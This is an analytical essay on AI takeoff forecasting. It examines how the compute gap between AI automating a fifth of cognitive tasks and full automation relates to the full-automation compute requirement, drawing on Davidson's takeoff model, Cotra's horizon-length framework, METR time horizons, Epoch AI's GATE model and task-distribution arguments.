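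Physical compute has also become a worse guide to which system is at the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. If effective compute tracks ability, those that did must have had more effective compute than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the physical compute, so Anthropic's methods in 2026 must have been more than five times as efficient as xAI's were in 2025.

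"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

Extrapolating older rates of progress to 2026 is also risky. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This suggests a jump in effective compute, but nobody has a reliable way to convert the faster decline into an effective-compute multiplier. METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of benchmark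 results.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists this as a basic fact about the measure. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A conversion that relies on pretraining alone would therefore rank GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 is more capable.

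Even the lowest conversion puts the frontier above 10²⁷, and the gains since Grok 4 make a figure above 10²⁸ more likely. The uncertainty matters most to forecasters who estimate T from brains or other comparisons in 2020 units. Someone who thinks full automation is 3 OOMs beyond today's best system doesn't need to convert anything, because T − F is 3 in any year's units if the same multiplier applies to T and F.

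### How much paid work can AI do?

Revenue gives the lowest estimate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year as of August. On Davidson's scale, where $500 billion corresponds to 1% of tasks, that is 0.2% of tasks. For the true share to be 20%, or $10 trillion, AI would have to be able to produce about $95 of value for every dollar customers now pay these two companies.

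That is possible, since customers may gain far more than they pay and many organisations have barely started using AI. Davidson also calls economic measures lagging indicators of ability. But his definition of "readily" gives organisations only a year to adapt. The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025. Another year of similar growth would take it to roughly $420 billion, which would still correspond to under 1% of tasks. Revenue would presumably grow faster if every organisation made adopting AI a priority.

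AI looks much better in tests of ability, at least for some work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on its tasks, near the limit of what METR could measure. But Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 report in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

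We can't turn either result into a percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. METR's tasks don't represent the whole economy. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single research organisation, and a model that fails to deliver a finished report may still have done half of the subtasks well. Davidson counts the subtasks, so AI could fail every test of whole assignments and still be past 20%.

Davidson's broad definition of cognitive work favors the opposite conclusion, because it includes the perceiving and deciding in manual jobs such as plumbing, and strong results in software are little evidence that AI can do that work. If desk jobs accounted for half of all cognitive work by value, AI that could do only desk work would have to do 40% of it to reach 20% overall. Davidson warned that his percentage was hard to measure and might be an artefact of his growth model, and no survey has yet measured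 it across the economy.

Outside testers also work with models that are behind the frontier. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it has released. A test of Fable 5.2 shows only that S is above Fable 5.2's effective compute. The bound should therefore use, as F, the effective compute of the best system tested on a wide range of paid work, which may be well below that of the largest run.

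Based on the revenue figures and Epoch AI's test, released AI was more likely than not still below 20% in late 2026. The case for this is much weaker than it was in 2022, when Davidson could put the share below 1%.

If AI is still short of 20% automation and the best tested system is at about 10²⁸, Davidson's concession no longer helps anyone who believes in a low requirement. His minimum of 10²⁷ was a guess about future systems, which a forecaster could revise, but developers have now built systems beyond it. For a full-automation requirement of 10³⁰, the gap must be under 2 OOMs, so his estimate of 2–3 is out of date. The higher frontier also rules out some gaps at higher requirements. If gaps can be as large as 8 OOMs, a frontier of 3 × 10²⁴ ruled some out only for requirements below about 10³²·⁵, while a frontier of 10²⁸ does so for all requirements below 10³⁶. In the example with equally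 likely gaps, the average is now 1.5 OOMs at 10³⁰ and 4.5 at 10³⁶.

If AI passed 20% automation somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, the gap to full automation is 2–3 OOMs at T = 30 and 8–9 OOMs at T = 36. On learning this, someone who expects full automation to take 10³⁰ FLOP would have to widen their estimate of the gap by only about 1 OOM, while someone who expects it to take 10³⁶ FLOP would have to widen theirs by about 4 OOMs or abandon the 10³⁶ estimate.

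## Do costly kinds of training make a high requirement and a wide gap go together?

The elimination argument links the gap to the full-automation requirement only through what forecasters know about existing AI. Davidson's main structural reason to link them is long-horizon training. This idea comes from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, in which the compute needed to train a model depends partly on how long the model has to work before it gets feedback on its performance.

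### Horizon length

Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes puts the report's view of training costs simply: bigger models cost more to train, and so do more complex tasks. Cotra's approximation has three terms:

training compute ≈ compute per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that amount is three or four words. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Cotra assumed it grows as roughly the 0.8th power of the parameter count, while research from 2022 suggests the two grow in proportion.

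Horizon length is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before it's clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once. Epoch AI suggests that if a model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. A model learning to run a company might need months of simulated work to get one useful result. Horizons are longer when feedback is delayed, sparse or noisy, or when situations that matter a lot rarely occur.

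Because the three terms multiply, each tenfold increase in horizon length adds 1 OOM to training compute, regardless of model size. Cotra called horizon length her largest source of uncertainty and divided it into three ranges.

| Range | Horizon in subjective seconds | Centre of the compute estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10³ | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
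| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 10³⁷ | 20% |

She gave another 25% to estimates from evolution, a human lifetime and the genome, and kept 10% for the possibility that all her estimates were far too low.

Suppose AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks with short horizons, using a model as large as full automation needs. The partial requirement is then 10³². If short horizons are enough for the hardest tasks too, the full requirement is also 10³² and horizon length adds nothing to the gap. If the hardest tasks need long horizons, the full requirement is 10³⁷ and horizon length adds 5 OOMs to the gap. The slope between these two cases is 1, because long horizons raise the full requirement and the gap by the same amount.

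In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first considers a one-second horizon for the easy tasks and a one-year horizon for the hardest. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the gap would be 7.5 OOMs, or more if the hardest tasks also needed a bigger model. He thinks the first horizon is too short and the second too long. Horizons of ten seconds and one month differ by about 5 OOMs, which is the basis for his figure of over 5 OOMs for horizon length.

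### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson also compared two existing systems. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaStar used 20,000 times as much compute, or 4.3 OOMs more, for a network of similar size.

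AlphaStar relied on reinforcement learning. Davidson attributed part of the difference to AlphaStar's longer horizon and part to noisier data and league training, in which many versions of the system play against one another. He thought the pair represented a broader pattern. He expected the gap to exceed 4 orders of magnitude if language models could automate some tasks but others needed reinforcement learning with a model of similar size.

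The comparison between AlphaStar and GPT-1 holds model size fixed but not ability. AlphaStar could beat almost all human players, while GPT-1 could do hardly any work that people would pay for. A language model has to be much larger than GPT-1 to be useful, and training a larger model takes more compute. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. That is close to AlphaStar's total, although GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many parameters. So reinforcement learning used far more compute per parameter, but that widens the gap only if the hardest tasks need models about as large as the easier ones do.

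Some evidence suggests that they might not. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the best model size for a given compute budget in several games and a digit-recognition task. In the games, the best size was consistently smaller than for models that generate text or images, sometimes by several OOMs. They also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the game Dota 2 as on recognising digits. They suspected that differences in horizon length explained much of this, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

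### Shared costs and extra costs

Even if long horizons are expensive, a forecaster may have other reasons to expect a high requirement, and some of those have no effect on the gap. To separate them, write the full requirement in OOMs as the sum of two parts:

T = A + H

A is the compute that all tasks need, and H is the extra compute that only the hardest tasks need. The easiest fifth of tasks need only A, so S = A and G = H. If A and H are independent, the covariance of G and T is just the variance of H, which gives:

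slope = Var(H) ÷ (Var(A) + Var(H))

The correlation between the gap and the full requirement is the square root of the slope. If a forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 OOMs for A and 2 for H, the variances are 9 and 4, so the slope is 4/13, or 0.31, and the correlation is 0.55. That would fit the "medium" correlation in Davidson's simulation.

Cotra's weights imply a standard deviation for H close to 2. If the weight on each of her three ranges is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of horizon length is about 2.4 OOMs, which would raise the slope to 0.38. Other values give very different slopes.

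| Standard deviation of A (OOMs) | Standard deviation of H (OOMs) | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If most of the uncertainty about the full requirement comes from A, the link between that requirement and the gap can be weak even if the structural argument is right about long horizons.

A forecaster whose best guesses are A = 32 and H = 4 expects T to be 36. If they learn that T is 30, but not why, a slope of 0.31 means they should lower H by 1.8 OOMs and A by 4.2, which leaves a gap of 2.2 OOMs. Davidson's estimate for a requirement of 10³⁰ was 2–3, so the structural argument can explain it about as well as elimination can. At 10³⁸, the same slope gives a gap of 4.6, below his estimate of 5–6. His estimates would make sense if extremely high values were more likely for H than for A,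 because H would then be the usual cause of an extreme T. That matches his view that a very high requirement would imply very long horizons.

People usually change their estimate of T for a reason, though, and the reason matters more than the average slope.

| Reason for a high full requirement | Part it belongs to | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms learn inefficiently from every kind of data | A | None |
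| Even the easiest fifth of tasks need a very large model | A | None |
| Only the hardest tasks need a very large model | H | Widens it |
| The hardest tasks give feedback only after weeks of work | H | Widens it |
| The hardest tasks demand very high reliability | H | Widens it |
| The hardest tasks have few examples to learn from | H | Widens it |

Model size appears twice because its effect depends on which tasks need the larger model. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size. A tenfold larger model would then add 2 OOMs to H if only the hardest tasks need it, or 2 OOMs to A if all tasks do.

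Suppose the forecaster with A = 32 and H = 4 discovers that all training needs a thousandth of the compute they had assumed. They should lower T to 33 and keep the gap at 4. If they discover instead that the hardest tasks need no special training, they should lower T to 32 and the gap to zero. This second discovery can't justify a requirement of 10³⁰, because H contributed only 4 OOMs.

A and H may not be independent. Inefficient algorithms might be especially bad at learning long tasks, in which case A and H would rise together. But larger models might be better at applying what they learn from short tasks to long ones, so a higher A could come with a lower H. Moderate dependence in either direction changes the slope only a little. If A has a standard deviation of 3 and H has one of 2, a correlation of 0.3 between them raises the slope to 0.35, and a correlation of −0.3 lowers it to 0.23.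 The correlation would have to be about −0.67 for the slope to reach zero.

### Do longer tasks need proportionally more training?

The estimates of 5 and 7.5 OOMs rest on the assumption that a tenfold longer horizon requires ten times as much compute. Hilton and colleagues tested this assumption by training models to label handwritten digits. The models received a reward immediately after each correct label, but the researchers made the training algorithm also credit each label with the rewards for later labels. Those later rewards did not depend on the earlier label, so they added noise, and the algorithm needed more examples to average it out.

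The researchers varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps and counted how many examples the models needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results roughly followed a straight line with an intercept:

examples needed = a + b × horizon length

The constant a is the number of examples needed to learn the task with immediate feedback, and b is the number of additional examples needed per step of horizon. Compute grows in proportion to the horizon only once b times the horizon is much larger than a. If, for illustration, the two are equal at a horizon of 1,000 seconds, going from ten seconds to one month multiplies the examples by about 2,600, or 3.4 OOMs, while the horizon grows by 5.4 OOMs. Hilton and colleagues weren't sure whether a ever becomes negligible for realistic tasks.

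Their experiment also bears on whether A and H can simply be added. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the compute needed at every model size by the same factor. If that holds generally, a long horizon adds the same number of OOMs to a small model's requirement as to a large one's. The measured curves of compute against model size did become somewhat shallower at long horizons, which the researchers attributed to undertrained models.

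The experiment leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. A digit classifier doesn't have to explore, and its choices don't affect which digit comes next. An AI learning to run a project may rarely succeed early in training, so it gets little feedback. The compute needed to train it could then rise faster than the horizon.

Developers can also train mostly on short tasks. The biological anchors formula uses the average horizon across all the data. If 1% of the data points have a one-month horizon and the rest have a ten-second horizon, the average is about 2,600 times ten seconds, and H is 3.4 OOMs. If 0.1% have the one-month horizon, H is 2.4 OOMs. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that when training AI agents, the number of steps an agent may take should adapt to its competence rather than always being set to the maximum. It cites the finding that horizon length multiplies compute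 by a constant factor, but only as background, so the citation isn't independent confirmation.

Language models seem to have benefited from such mixtures. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that training might consist of 90% next-word prediction, 9% short exercises such as simple coding problems, and 1% everything else. Models trained in roughly this way could already complete some programming tasks that take people 15 minutes or more. The guess dates from 2025, and developers have since put more effort into training agents.

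METR's measurements allow a rough comparison between task length and compute. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models going back to 2019. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours.

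METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and AI Futures Project gives a range of three to seven months to allow for faster growth since 2024. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to a 2025 analysis by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten cites. Dividing the growth rate of effective compute by that of time horizons gives the extra effective compute that accompanied each tenfold increase in task length.

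| Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth per year | Effective compute per OOM of task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.0 OOMs |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 OOMs |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 0.9 OOMs |

The faster rates appear to fit the assumption that ten times the length needs ten times the compute, but the table probably overstates the compute needed for longer tasks alone, because the same compute also produced larger models and better performance on short tasks. Part of the acceleration also came from models that use more compute while answering, which training compute doesn't include. Another possible reason, METR suggested, is that reinforcement learning after pretraining may lengthen time horizons with less compute than pretraining does. It also warned that the gains might be a one-off.

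METR chose a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a rough threshold for AI that would transform the economy. That is about ten times Mythos Preview's 16 hours. At the exchange rates in the table, reaching it would take 1 to 2 OOMs of effective compute, far less than the 5 OOMs that Davidson got from comparing ten seconds with one month. The estimate applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which METR (2026) describes as self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves collaboration. H could easily be larger, because it depends on the hardest tasks in the whole economy.

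It may not be possible to predict H from small training runs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted performance against total training compute. An agent's average score did not extrapolate well to larger runs, although a rating based on the Elo system used in chess did. The study also argues that reinforcement learning does not follow scaling laws in every environment. Where it doesn't, nobody can work out how much compute a difficult task needs by extrapolating from smaller experiments.

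### Doubts about horizon length

Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change to a model during training, while METR's time horizon is the human working time of the tasks a finished model can do. METR cited Cotra's biological anchors report as earlier work on a similar idea, but neither quantity determines the other. A model could complete a 16-hour task after training only on short ones, and judging a change that affects a ten-second task could take thousands of examples.

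This confusion affects the argument that METR's results have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon estimate. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and some that take hours, so full automation must need a horizon longer than seconds. But Cotra estimated that short-horizon training would be enough for a brain-sized model at around 10³² FLOP, far more than developers have used so far. If models learned to do hour-long tasks mainly from short exercises, METR's results may even support the short-horizon estimate.

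Human working time is also an odd measure of difficulty for AI. AI Futures Project gives the example of Claude spending hours wandering through Pokémon levels a person could finish in minutes. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* uses METR's measure as an example of how widely discussed forecasts can spread confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

Very long horizons may add little. People finish long projects by dividing them into stages, checking their progress and changing the plan when something goes wrong. An AI that learned to do this over a week might need few new skills to do it over a year. The AI Futures Project therefore expects each further tenfold increase in task length to become easier. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if employees often leave a company within a year, then a series of workers with horizons under a year can do valuable long-term work.

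Long tasks could also be hard to train on for reasons other than compute. The AI Futures Project calculates that a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. Developers can run many games in parallel, but they can't run a billion realistic companies or political campaigns. If AIs have to wait for suitable practice on the hardest tasks, takeoff may be slow even with a narrow compute gap.

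Davidson himself is unsure whether AGI would need a very different horizon from AI at the 20% mark, and the answer directly affects the slope. If the two needed similar horizons, long-horizon training would be part of A and would raise both requirements equally.

The doubts about very long and very short horizons also reduce the spread of H. Astral Codex Ten favours horizons of hours to days, and cites the AI Futures Project's guess that AI would need a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. If horizon length is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale between an hour and three months, its standard deviation is only about 1 OOM. With a standard deviation of 3 for A, the slope falls to about 0.1, and forecasters have little reason to link the gap to the full requirement on the basis of horizon length.

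But uncertainty about A has probably fallen too. In 2020, nobody had trained a system that came close to doing a fifth of cognitive work, and estimates of A relied heavily on comparisons with brains. If AI at around 10²⁸ FLOP is now only slightly short of 20%, as someone impressed by its progress in software might believe, A is probably between 28 and 31. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.5. Someone who thinks AI is still far from 20% has no such upper limit on A, and should expect a weaker link.

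## Does the shape of the automation curve tie the gap to the requirement?

An automation curve shows what share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. If the hardest tasks need a lot of training compute, the curve reaches 100% only at a high level of effective compute, but the gap also depends on where the curve passes 20%. If a lower full-automation requirement compresses the whole curve, those two points move closer together and the gap narrows.

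Davidson's model lets the user choose whether the gap grows with the full-automation requirement. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, makes the gap grow with the requirement by design.

### The gap as a fraction

The automation curve in *GATE* has three parts. At low levels of compute, the share of tasks AI can automate stays at a starting value, 10% by default. Above a threshold, the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute. Once compute reaches the full-automation requirement, the share is 100%. If C is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute and f₀ is the starting share, the rising part is:

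f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (C − (T − G)) ÷ G

The user doesn't enter G directly, but chooses a "FLOP gap fraction", written φ here, which is the gap divided by the distance from the frontier to full automation:

G = φ × (T − F)

F describes the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so F is 25.7 and stays fixed throughout a simulation. φ defaults to 0.55 and ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

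| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | OOMs above the frontier | Gap if φ = 0.4 | Gap if φ = 0.55 | Gap if φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10³³ | 7.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 10³⁶·⁵ | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 10⁴¹ | 15.3 | 6.1 | 8.4 | 12.2 |

Epoch AI sets the default requirement at 10³⁶·⁵ and permits values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, so the first row extends the rule beyond its intended range. The slope equals φ, or 0.55, which is close to the average of 0.5 in Davidson's paired estimates, although the gaps are wider than his for requirements of 10³³ and above.

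Most of that difference may come from definitions. The formula for φ measures the gap from the 20% point, but on the curve the gap begins where the share first rises above 10%. A footnote allows either reading. If the gap begins at 10%, AI reaches 20% a ninth of the way up. Davidson's 20% comes later because his weights use 2020 earnings and so exclude work that computers had already taken over, which is roughly what the starting 10% represents. His 20% is therefore a fifth of the remaining 90%, which corresponds to 28% on the curve. That point is a fifth of the way up, so his gap is four-fifths of G. On this reading, *GATE* gives gaps of 3.2, 4.5 and 5.9 OOMs at requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹. Davidson guessed 3, 4 and 6 for the same requirements.

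This close match would be good evidence for a slope of about a half if Epoch AI had reached its fraction independently and for reasons that apply however large the full-automation requirement is.

### Where the default comes from

Epoch AI allows a wide range for φ because it describes its evidence as weak. For the default, *GATE* cites research suggesting that current AI could automate some tasks that older systems couldn't, along with predictions, including Davidson's, that AI might automate much more within a decade. At the trend growth rate of the time, a decade would add 5 OOMs of compute and take the frontier to about 10³⁰·⁵. If AI passes 20% there and full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵, the gap is 6 OOMs out of 10.8, which gives 0.55.

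The paper gives 0.55 in its parameter table but 0.52 at the start of this explanation. The arithmetic supports 0.55, so 0.52 is probably left over from a draft. Using 0.52 would only narrow the default gap from 5.9 OOMs to 5.6.

The low end of the range reflects the view of several AI researchers that abilities could improve rapidly over a small increase in compute. If 2 OOMs took AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, automating all of it would take 4. Dividing 4 by a distance of about 11 OOMs gives 0.36, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.4. For the high end, Epoch AI supposes that automation starts to rise after only 2 more OOMs, which leaves 9 of the 11 OOMs, or about 0.8.

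All of these reasons concern the size of the gap in OOMs, which Epoch AI converts into fractions at a single requirement, 10³⁶·⁵. At other requirements, the same reasons imply gaps quite different from those a constant fraction would give.

| Assumption | Gap at 10³³ | Gap at 10³⁶·⁵ | Gap at 10⁴¹ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes 20% at 10³⁰·⁵ (default) | 2.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 1 |
| The gap is 4 OOMs wide (low end) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
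| AI passes 20% after 2 more OOMs (high end) | 5.3 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 1 |
| The gap is 0.55 of the distance | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 0.55 |

So the evidence behind the default supports a slope of 1, and the reasoning behind the low end supports a slope of 0. The slope of 0.55 appears only when Epoch AI turns these numbers into fractions and holds the fraction constant.

A fraction is convenient, though, because any value between 0 and 1 puts the partial-automation requirement between the frontier and the full requirement, which keeps the gap within the upper limit set by existing AI. The gap also affects whether the software can solve the model, because automation jumps if the gap is too narrow and can stall if it is too wide. *GATE* advises users to stay within the recommended range.

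Even so, the fraction doesn't always put the threshold above the level of AI at the start of the simulation. Developers in the model can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the AI. By default, up to 5 OOMs of extra running compute can replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute. This leaves the gap unchanged because it brings both ends closer by the same number of OOMs. But the simulation then begins with AI that performs as if it had been trained with 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If φ is 0.8 and the full requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so AI has passed it before the simulation starts.

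A constant fraction also makes the difficulty of the tasks depend on when someone runs the model. With the default settings, automation starts to rise at 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a user waits until the frontier has advanced by 2 OOMs, then starts again with the same fraction and full requirement, that threshold rises more than tenfold, to 4.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, although none of the tasks has become harder. To keep the threshold at 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the user would have to raise φ to about 0.67.

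The moving threshold makes more sense if φ represents ignorance about where the 20% point lies. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it lies somewhere between the frontier and the full requirement, and considers every position on the logarithmic scale equally likely. They should expect the gap to be half the distance from the frontier to the full requirement on that scale, which is close to the default of 0.55. If the frontier advances and AI still hasn't reached 20%, they should also expect the 20% point to be higher than they had thought. But this link between the gap and the requirement is evidential and adds no support for a structural one. It agrees with Davidson's estimates partly because both allow for the limits of existing AI.

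The units also don't match. Epoch AI took the full requirement from Cotra, who measured it with 2020 algorithms, but set algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. If efficiency had doubled every year in between, the frontier would be 1.6 × 10²⁷ in Cotra's units, and every gap in the φ = 0.55 column would be 0.8 OOMs narrower, but the slope would stay the same.

Epoch AI's current documentation gives the same default, frontier and reasons, including the admission that the evidence is weak. Epoch AI also warns that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable, and presents the results as conditional on the inputs rather than as its own forecasts. When a user changes only the full requirement, the resulting change in the gap is therefore best treated as part of the model's set-up, not as a finding.

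### Does each OOM buy more when the requirement is low?

A better argument for a constant fraction than Epoch AI's starts from uncertainty about how much compute each step of AI progress takes. Suppose each step is roughly as large as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and a forecaster thinks AI needs four more steps to automate 20% of tasks and nine to automate 100%. If a step takes 1 OOM of compute, full automation is 9 OOMs beyond the frontier and the gap is 5. If it takes half an OOM, full automation is 4.5 OOMs away and the gap is 2.5. In both cases, the gap is five-ninths (0.56) of the distance to full automation.

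On this view, a low requirement means that each order of magnitude of compute adds more capability, so every part of the automation curve shortens in the same proportion. The gap would then be structurally linked to the requirement.

The argument only works if the forecaster is mainly uncertain about the compute per step, which is the easiest of these quantities to learn about. Developers can compare models they have already trained to see how much each OOM of compute improved them. They have much less evidence about how many steps remain. Suppose each step takes 1 OOM, and the forecaster is confident that 20% automation takes four steps but unsure whether full automation takes nine or fourteen. The gap is then either 5 or 10 OOMs. The full-automation requirement and the gap both vary by 5 OOMs, so the slope is 1.

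The argument also fails if the curve is flat for a long time and then steep. Employers might get little from AI until it reaches some level of reliability, and then it could take over the remaining tasks within 2 more OOMs of compute. Lowering the full requirement from 10³⁶·⁵ to 10³³ would then shorten the flat part by 3.5 OOMs and leave the gap at 2 OOMs.

The automation curve in *GATE* has a long flat part. With the default settings, the share of tasks AI can automate stays constant for 4.9 OOMs of compute, then rises by about 15 percentage points per OOM. If the full-automation requirement is 10³³, the rise is 22 points per OOM. The share doesn't rise on the flat part in either case, so a steeper rise can't explain why the flat part should shrink too.

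### When only the hardest tasks are uncertain

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start with tasks rather than the automation curve. They break work into very small tasks, such as recalling an economic theory or recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. AI can automate the share of tasks that need less compute than the current limit. Korinek and Suh mean the compute for performing a task, not for training an AI to do it, but a distribution of training requirements would work the same way.

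The automation curve is then the cumulative distribution of the tasks' compute needs, and it can have any shape. The partial-automation requirement is the 20th percentile of that distribution, which depends on many tasks, while the full-automation requirement is the maximum, which depends only on the hardest task. If the 20th of 100 equally valuable tasks needs 10²⁸ FLOP and the hardest needs 10³³, the gap is 5 OOMs. If the hardest turns out to need 10³⁸, the gap doubles to 10 OOMs, even though the other 99 tasks are unchanged.

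Uncertainty about the full requirement probably comes disproportionately from such tasks, because they are least like anything AI has done so far. This suggests a slope closer to 1 than to 0.55.

Korinek and Suh consider both bounded and unbounded distributions. A bounded distribution has a hardest task, and AI reaches full automation once it can meet that task's requirement. They justify the bounded case by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing power. In an unbounded distribution, some tasks always remain out of reach, so the full-automation requirement and the gap are both infinite.

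Their main unbounded example is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks left over falls as a power of the available compute:

1 − f = (x₀ ÷ x)^λ

Here x is the available compute, x₀ is the compute the easiest task needs, and a smaller λ means a longer tail. The table shows how far compute must rise above x₀ for two illustrative values of λ.

| Share of tasks AI can do | OOMs above the easiest task if λ = 0.5 | OOMs above the easiest task if λ = 1 |
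|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 4 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 3 |

If λ is 0.5, going from 99% to 99.9% automation takes another 2 OOMs, as does each further 90% cut in the remaining tasks. Measured from the same 20% point, the gap is 3.8 OOMs for a forecaster who treats 99% as full automation and 5.8 for one who requires 99.9%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson sometimes defines AGI as able to do "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and on a curve like this, the percentage chosen to count as "virtually all" could change the gap by several OOMs.

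However, the same distribution can also make the gap a constant fraction of the distance from the easiest task to the endpoint. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 halves every distance in the table, so if a forecaster is unsure about λ but has settled on 99% as the endpoint, the gap is always 95% of that distance. The Pareto distribution therefore supports proportional scaling when the uncertainty is about the whole spread of tasks, and a slope of about 1 when it is about the endpoint.

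Korinek and Suh also describe a scenario in which AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most cognitive jobs, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. AI would pass 20% automation early, however long the tail was. They built these distributions to explore what would happen to wages and output, not to estimate how hard real tasks are. For their two scenarios that reach AGI, they took the timing from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess of 5 to 20 years. Their framework shows which facts about tasks are needed to determine the slope, but doesn't provide them.

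### Jobs that share subtasks

A task counts towards Davidson's 20% only if AI can readily perform it. If automating part of a job is difficult in practice, AI may do little useful work until it can do nearly all of the job.

Davidson illustrates this with a toy case in which each job needs 90 of 100 subtasks, so any two jobs overlap heavily. AI learns the subtasks one at a time in random order. An organisation can use AI for part of a job only once AI can do 80 of the job's 90 subtasks.

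After AI has learned n subtasks, it can do about 0.9 × n of the 90 that a job needs, so it reaches the 80 required for partial automation when n is about 89. The timing varies a little because each job leaves out a different ten subtasks. AI can partially automate about one job in eight after learning 87 subtasks, about one in three after 88, and all of them after 90. Most jobs can't be fully automated until AI learns the 100th subtask, because nine in ten need whichever subtask comes last.

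Without the barrier, AI would reach partial automation (20%) at the 20th subtask, leaving a gap of 80 subtasks. The barrier delays partial automation until about the 89th subtask, which cuts the gap to about 11. If the subtasks are evenly spaced in orders of magnitude of compute, the gap shrinks from 80% of their total spread to about 11%.

The gap is still a fixed proportion of the spread between the easiest and hardest subtasks. Suppose the easiest needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 frontier. If the hardest needs 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, the spread is 10.8 OOMs and the gap is 1.2 OOMs. If the hardest needs only 10³³ FLOP, the spread is 7.3 OOMs and the gap is 0.8 OOMs. The barrier makes the gap much narrower and reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.11, so anyone who finds practical barriers convincing has less reason to adjust their estimate of the gap when their estimate of the full requirement changes.

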